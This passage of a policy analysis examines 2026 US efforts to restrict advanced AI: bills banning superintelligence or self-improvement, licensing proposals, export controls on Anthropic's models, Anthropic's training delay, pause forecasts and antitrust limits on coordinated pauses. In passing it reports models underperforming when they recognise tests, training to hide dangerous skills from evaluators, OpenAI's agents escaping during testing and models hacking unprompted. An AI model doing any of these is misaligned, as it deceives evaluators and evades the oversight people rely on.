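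Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a computing limit, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the traits. The sponsors could reply that a company may remove the forbidden ability and keep the rest. That might work for weapons knowledge, some of which developers can leave out of the training data. It is much less plausible for AI research, because a model that can write and debug ordinary software can also do so for the software that trains AI. Security poses a similar problem, because the skill that lets a model break into a bank's systems also lets it find the flaws the bank needs to fix.

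The criminal penalties make this worse because, as Schlangen points out, they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a reckless person usually knows about a serious risk and ignores it. An engineer who trains a coding assistant knows that someone may use it to speed up AI research, and could risk prosecution without intending that use.

A court might also find the phrase "could lead to" too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. The justices objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how much risk was enough. A judge applying this bill would have to imagine how a trait might develop into superintelligence, which nobody has seen. The listed traits are more concrete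 than the general phrase, so a court could keep the list and discard the rest.

Most of the bill concerns what AI can do, and the charge of censorship is weak against those parts. A rule on deceiving humans is closer to regulating expression, and a ban on possessing a model could reopen the unsettled question of whether its weights count as speech.

### Lost benefits and the sponsors' replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes new restrictions on technology, objects that the bill would deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Casar answered that he is excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and that most systems could continue. Who is right depends on which part of the bill they are discussing.

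The pause would not affect many useful scientific systems. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps biologists look for drugs, needed only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. But a hospital that uses a leading general-purpose chatbot to summarise medical records might have to stop if the chatbot's hacking ability made it illegal to deploy, even though the hospital never uses that ability. This loss would be immediate, unlike the loss of a cancer cure that superintelligence might have found in the distant future.

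The permanent ban has a different drawback. If superintelligence could do things that no weaker system can, people would go without those benefits until Congress repealed the ban. Nobody can estimate that loss or the chance of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Swante Scholz, who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Someone who agrees would accept almost any loss of benefits to prevent it, while someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would accept very little.

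Some people who worry about AI also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the first version within hours in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He supports a federal AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the bill neglects the harm AI does now and that authoritarians could exploit its rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary".

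Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could build more capable and autonomous systems only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they had enough control over them. Narrow tools, and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy, would still be allowed. The requirement to demonstrate control gives companies an incentive to solve the safety problem, whereas under a permanent ban a company that solved it would gain nothing until Congress changed the law. But if the authority was never satisfied, the result would be the same as a ban.

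Sanders addressed rivalry with other countries by comparing the task to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison supports his case for talks with China more than for acting first, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles together. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

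### Defining a forbidden capability

Every bill on superintelligence has to forbid something that doesn't exist yet, and American politicians don't agree on what the word means. Sanders wants to send people to prison for building superintelligence, while President Trump uses the word for AI in general, a technology he wants America to win with. On 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A week later, an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

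An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defined superintelligence more narrowly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, describes superintelligence as AI that can operate on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. A system must have all three features, so a model that hacks well but can't modify itself would not qualify. Under the Sanders bill, a system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions, and any one of six traits is enough for a violation.

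Mistakes in the definition of superintelligence would also do little harm in Hawley's bill, because it mainly orders officials to study the subject. Under the text on congress.wiki, a federal programme would test AI systems and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The responsible secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If officials wrongly labelled a system superintelligent, it would undergo some unnecessary tests, but nobody would go to prison. The bill had not reached a floor debate.

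A legislature can base a rule on what goes into a model, such as computing power, or on what the model can do. A computing limit lets developers know in advance whether the rule covers them, as the 1974 list of ingredients did for biologists, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is.

People worry about what AI systems can do, but developers often discover a system's abilities only after training it. They would therefore often be unable to tell whether a system violated a ban on developing certain abilities until they had built it. Tests are also imperfect. Marcus calls the sponsors naive about how complicated it is to measure AI, and a model may perform below its ability because the testers prompted it poorly or because it recognised the test.

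Computation thresholds and capability tests work better together. A law could use the amount of computation to decide which training runs officials must watch, and require developers to test the unfinished model at intervals. If a test showed, for example, that the model could take over a realistic copy of a company's network without help, the developer would have to stop training and report the result. Only continuing would be a crime. People could still dispute the tests, but engineers would know what the law required before they risked prison.

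### A ban on AI that improves itself

In November Casar began to promote a smaller measure, writing "Ban RSI" on X. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs something better still. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those who warned early this century that such a process could quickly escape human oversight. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that he thought might attract Republicans.

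This idea has some advantages over S. 5493. It addresses the process that could make AI progress too fast for anyone to control, and it would let people keep the chatbots they use today. Legislators also wouldn't have to decide what counts as human-level performance.

However, they would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. Schlangen found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is the trait about AI research, which would reopen the dispute about Claude.

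Self-improvement is difficult to ban because companies have moved towards it in small steps. An engineer may get Claude to correct an error in training software, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. Claude may also propose an experiment, run it and report the result to a person who decides what to do next. Most supporters of a ban want to forbid the far end, where a model would plan and train its successor without anyone's approval, and the successor would do the same.

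One advantage of limiting the share of research that AI leads is that Anthropic already estimates that share. By its estimate, Anthropic would have exceeded a 25% limit set by Congress in August. But a company could get back under the limit by having an employee formally approve each of Claude's plans, without changing anything else. The company would also measure its own compliance, using its own models.

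A simpler law would forbid AI from starting a large training run, or changing the instructions for one, without the approval of a named person who has seen the plan and the safety results. Inspectors could check records of those approvals. The law would prevent a fully automatic loop, but it would not slow down a company whose managers approved everything within minutes. A stricter version might also require a delay between generations of AI, which would turn it into a series of short moratoria.

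A particularly bad side effect of banning automated AI research is that the ban could also restrict research on making AI safe, where AI agents have become useful. The law would have to either exempt that work or give up its benefits, and the same experiment often serves both safety and AI development. By early December, Casar's proposal seemed to have no published text.

### Three bills without a general ban

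Other members of Congress want to let a regulator stop dangerous models without banning a whole category in advance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three such proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the federal freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

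| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaws superintelligence and precursor traits, and pauses training above 10^25 operations | In the Senate since 23 September; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
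| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act interferes least with companies. Without binding standards, a developer would not know exactly what it had to achieve, and the regulator would have to justify each decision to block a model. Deciding case by case may suit a technology that changes every few months, but if the regulator hesitated, the model could be released.

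Under the MONITOR Act, a company has to wait for permission before it releases a model, so delay favours caution. This licensing resembles the approval stage of the Sanders bill, without the permanent ban or the opening pause. Its weakness is that it applies only at release. It does not cover testing, during which OpenAI's agents escaped, or a company's use of an unreleased model for its own research, which can go on for months.

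The SAFE AI Act covers that gap better, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before the public does. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company whose model broke into a stranger's computers would be liable even if nobody had told the model to do so. The act's power to limit the growth of capabilities could amount to a moratorium if the government set the permitted rate at zero. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and developers will have four times as much computing capacity by then if it keeps doubling every nine months.

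A regulator who judges models one at a time doesn't need a legal definition of superintelligence, but must still decide what "dangerous" means. A broad power to block models could also let an administration punish a company whose politics it disliked. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would reduce that risk. They would also slow the regulator down, which matters if a model can copy itself or break into other systems within hours.

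None of the four proposals will pass Congress easily. Cappelletti wrote in September that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled both chambers and legislators had failed to agree even on milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. If theirs lapses, Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it, and could then rewrite the list of traits.

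## Limits imposed without new law: export controls and company pauses

In 2026 some limits on the most advanced AI took effect while Congress was still debating its bills. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models for 19 days. The government could enforce this limit, but it published very little about how it had reached the decision. In November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. It explained the delay publicly and can end it at any time.

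### Two models disappear for 19 days

Export controls let the government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most of them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules also cover a "deemed export", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. If a firm shows restricted chip designs to a French engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to France.

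On 12 June 2026 the department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company switched off both models for everyone late that night. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship, so Anthropic probably had no quick way to exclude only foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they now need to check their users' nationality.

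The government's stated reason was national security. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to concerns about the models' security capabilities, which had let Mythos find old flaws in widely used software. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means that an exported item reaches someone the controls are meant to exclude. Both models returned on 1 July.

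Export controls were an awkward way to prevent misuse of a model that is good at hacking. American criminals can misuse such a model too, but the order covered only foreigners, including people in allied countries who wanted to repair their own software. It affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreign.

The legal basis was also questionable. A Claude customer receives only the model's answers, and since 2009 the bureau had generally advised that letting foreigners run computations on an American company's machines is not an export. Published software is also mostly outside the rules, so officials could hardly have applied them to a company that had already posted its model for anyone to download.

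### When voluntary review becomes licensing

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Companies may give the government an unreleased model up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, the legal publication Lawfare reported. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss noted that the government will classify the benchmarks that decide which models qualify, so the public may never see them.

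The order contains a disclaimer that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise. The action contradicted the promise politically but may not have done so legally, because the disclaimer limits what officials can do under that section and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. An analysis in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. Export controls gave the government at least an arguable statutory basis for restricting particular models.

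OpenAI was affected next, without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

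People with very different politics have called the result licensing, including the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that the supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval. In July, however, a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The same report cited two people who said the government had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models before the public.

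The official's answer may be narrowly correct, since OpenAI could probably have ignored the request without breaking a law. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, and a request from a government that can do that is hard to refuse. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened that summer.

Whether it still fits is harder to judge, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in Lawfare. It lists basic facts that were still unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether a participating company may share its models with foreign governments.

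### The government's case

Officials faced a serious risk that criminals and hostile states could use a model like Mythos to exploit software flaws before anyone repaired them. Congress had not passed a law for this situation, and writing one would have taken far too long to address the danger. The controls lasted less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days for a full launch. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

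Some secrecy is also reasonable. A published list of tests might show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most. It could also let a developer train a model to do badly on those tests while keeping the dangerous skill.

These arguments justify classifying a test on breaking into power stations, but not hiding the procedure around it. The government could, without helping attackers, publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what kinds of danger count and how a company can appeal. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials for dismissing the risks and so failing to hire the experts they needed. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded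 in technical facts".

### Is a secret standard worse than an open ban?

No public evidence shows that officials restricted Claude or GPT-5.6 because of opinions the models expressed. The known reasons concern hacking, so the charge of censorship in its ordinary sense is unproven, but outsiders cannot check it. If Congress banned models that can take over a company's network, a developer could read the law, dispute the test and sue. The public would see the same short announcement when officials delay a model under an unpublished standard, whether their reason was good or very bad.

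The Center for American Progress, a political opponent of Trump, describes how the government could abuse its power over new AI models. It could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly require a model to avoid certain content. These examples are hypothetical, but Trump had already ordered federal agencies to avoid models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion, and a federal judge had found that his administration probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements during their dispute over military uses.

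The Supreme Court ruled on informal government pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, and the state called its notices advice. But the Court considered their effect, which was that distributors stopped selling the books, and held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. OpenAI resembles the distributors in one respect, since it also acted on a request backed by an obvious threat. However, no court has decided whether releasing a model is expression, as books plainly are.

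Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that any system that licenses model weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts eventually treat weights as speech. The three *Freedman* safeguards that the judges applied to Daniel Bernstein's encryption program would be a sensible minimum. The June 2026 process would probably have failed them, because it had no publicly known fixed deadline and did not require the government to go to court first. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

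The June restrictions were therefore closer to censorship in procedure than an open ban would have been, even if their purpose was entirely proper. OpenAI lost much less than Anthropic but was in some ways worse placed, because Anthropic at least had a written order to challenge. The formal approval bills in Congress would partly correct this by making the government explain its decisions. The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure and a right for Congress to overrule a restriction.

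### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the dangers of AI in the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could learn so much from current models about what goes wrong.

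Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

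Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. This wait is an experiment, and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants a law to require.

The release pause protects the public from misuse but does little to slow research, because a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell. The 14-day wait slightly slows the use of AI to build better AI, but customers can still use the model. Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough and when the experiment is over. After earlier, temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not case-by-case decisions.

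### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, estimated that the training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The figure comes from a simulation of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next generation. The forecasters compare when AI reaches various levels of ability with and without a given restriction. They do not know many of the inputs, so the median comes from a wide range of results. The main assumption is that research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments, so the January run should start from a better position than a November run would have. On this estimate, the pause sets the company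 back by about 5 to 7% of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

Waiting periods look more useful in the same model, because they apply again with every new generation. Lifland estimated their effect on the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

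| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates in the bottom row for automated research and white-collar work assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. If small improvements were exempt, a company could release many minor updates and claim that none of them advanced the frontier. Even under good conditions the gain is modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two sets of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same simulation.

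That simulation assumes very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. If progress depends more on large training runs than the model assumes, a six-week delay would matter more than estimated.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right. In six weeks, Anthropic may lose customers and perhaps its lead, but the delay may hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, particularly if OpenAI or Google builds it first.

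The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the next model, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives only three days later. But outsiders would need to see the security work to know how much it achieved. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which the length of the delay does not capture.

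In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) criticises Anthropic by comparing it to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that it takes six more generations of Claude to reach the edge. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. His comparison is fair if the aim is to avoid superintelligence altogether, but a little harsh on a company testing whether a waiting period works at all.

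### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

A much longer delay would be easier for Anthropic if its rivals joined in, but an agreement between the companies to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se" and don't let the companies argue that they were reasonable.

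Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example of anticompetitive conduct. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, the price goes up and customers can't buy elsewhere. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court would see a coordinated pause in much the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

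The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, even if a rival learns of the pause and follows. A signed promise by several companies to stop together carries the greatest risk. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests its models and tells it when to pause. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work, just as an agreement between them would.

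Companies will trust a pause only if it has clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but in court those same features would be good evidence that an agreement exists.

A safety motive may not protect companies that agree to a pause from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap work would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not argue that competition was bad for their profession. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, whose worst risks fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

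### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development at the expense of people who pay for chatbots (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

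Two of these statements are especially useful to the subscribers, who can present them as an offer and an acceptance. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. But Amodei's request for permission also suggests that no agreement existed yet. Altman's clear promise, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, was to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and evaluators do not in themselves reduce anyone's output.

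The subscribers therefore seem to have a weak case on the public evidence. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The subscribers would also have to show a loss, which is difficult because all four companies kept improving their products. Private messages between executives could strengthen the case if it gets far enough for the subscribers' lawyers to read them. By early December, the court had apparently not ruled on the claims.

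### A waiver, guidance or a law

Amodei wanted the US government to grant a narrow waiver for safety talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss release dates could also learn a great deal about each other's prices and plans. An agreed limit on the pace of development would also benefit the companies already ahead. A bipartisan bill from July, described in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), would exempt only the sharing of information about threats. It would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a new kind of attack, but would not let the two companies agree to postpone a training run.

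Some antitrust specialists prefer something milder than an exemption. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, but thinks new federal guidelines could explain when a pause might be judged by the rule of reason instead of being illegal per se. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter stating whether it intends to sue.

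Guidance would probably be enough for joint research, shared tests and warnings about attacks. It is much less useful for a pause, because neither a letter nor guidelines would prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing. The four subscribers could still have filed their case even if regulators had approved what Amodei and Altman wrote. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved under it have a defence against antitrust claims. But a court might doubt that the Act covers an agreement to produce less.

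Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of danger, the companies would not need to agree on anything. Until then, a company can safely announce its own delay, let outsiders check it, and hope that its rivals independently decide to follow, which is roughly what Anthropic did in November.
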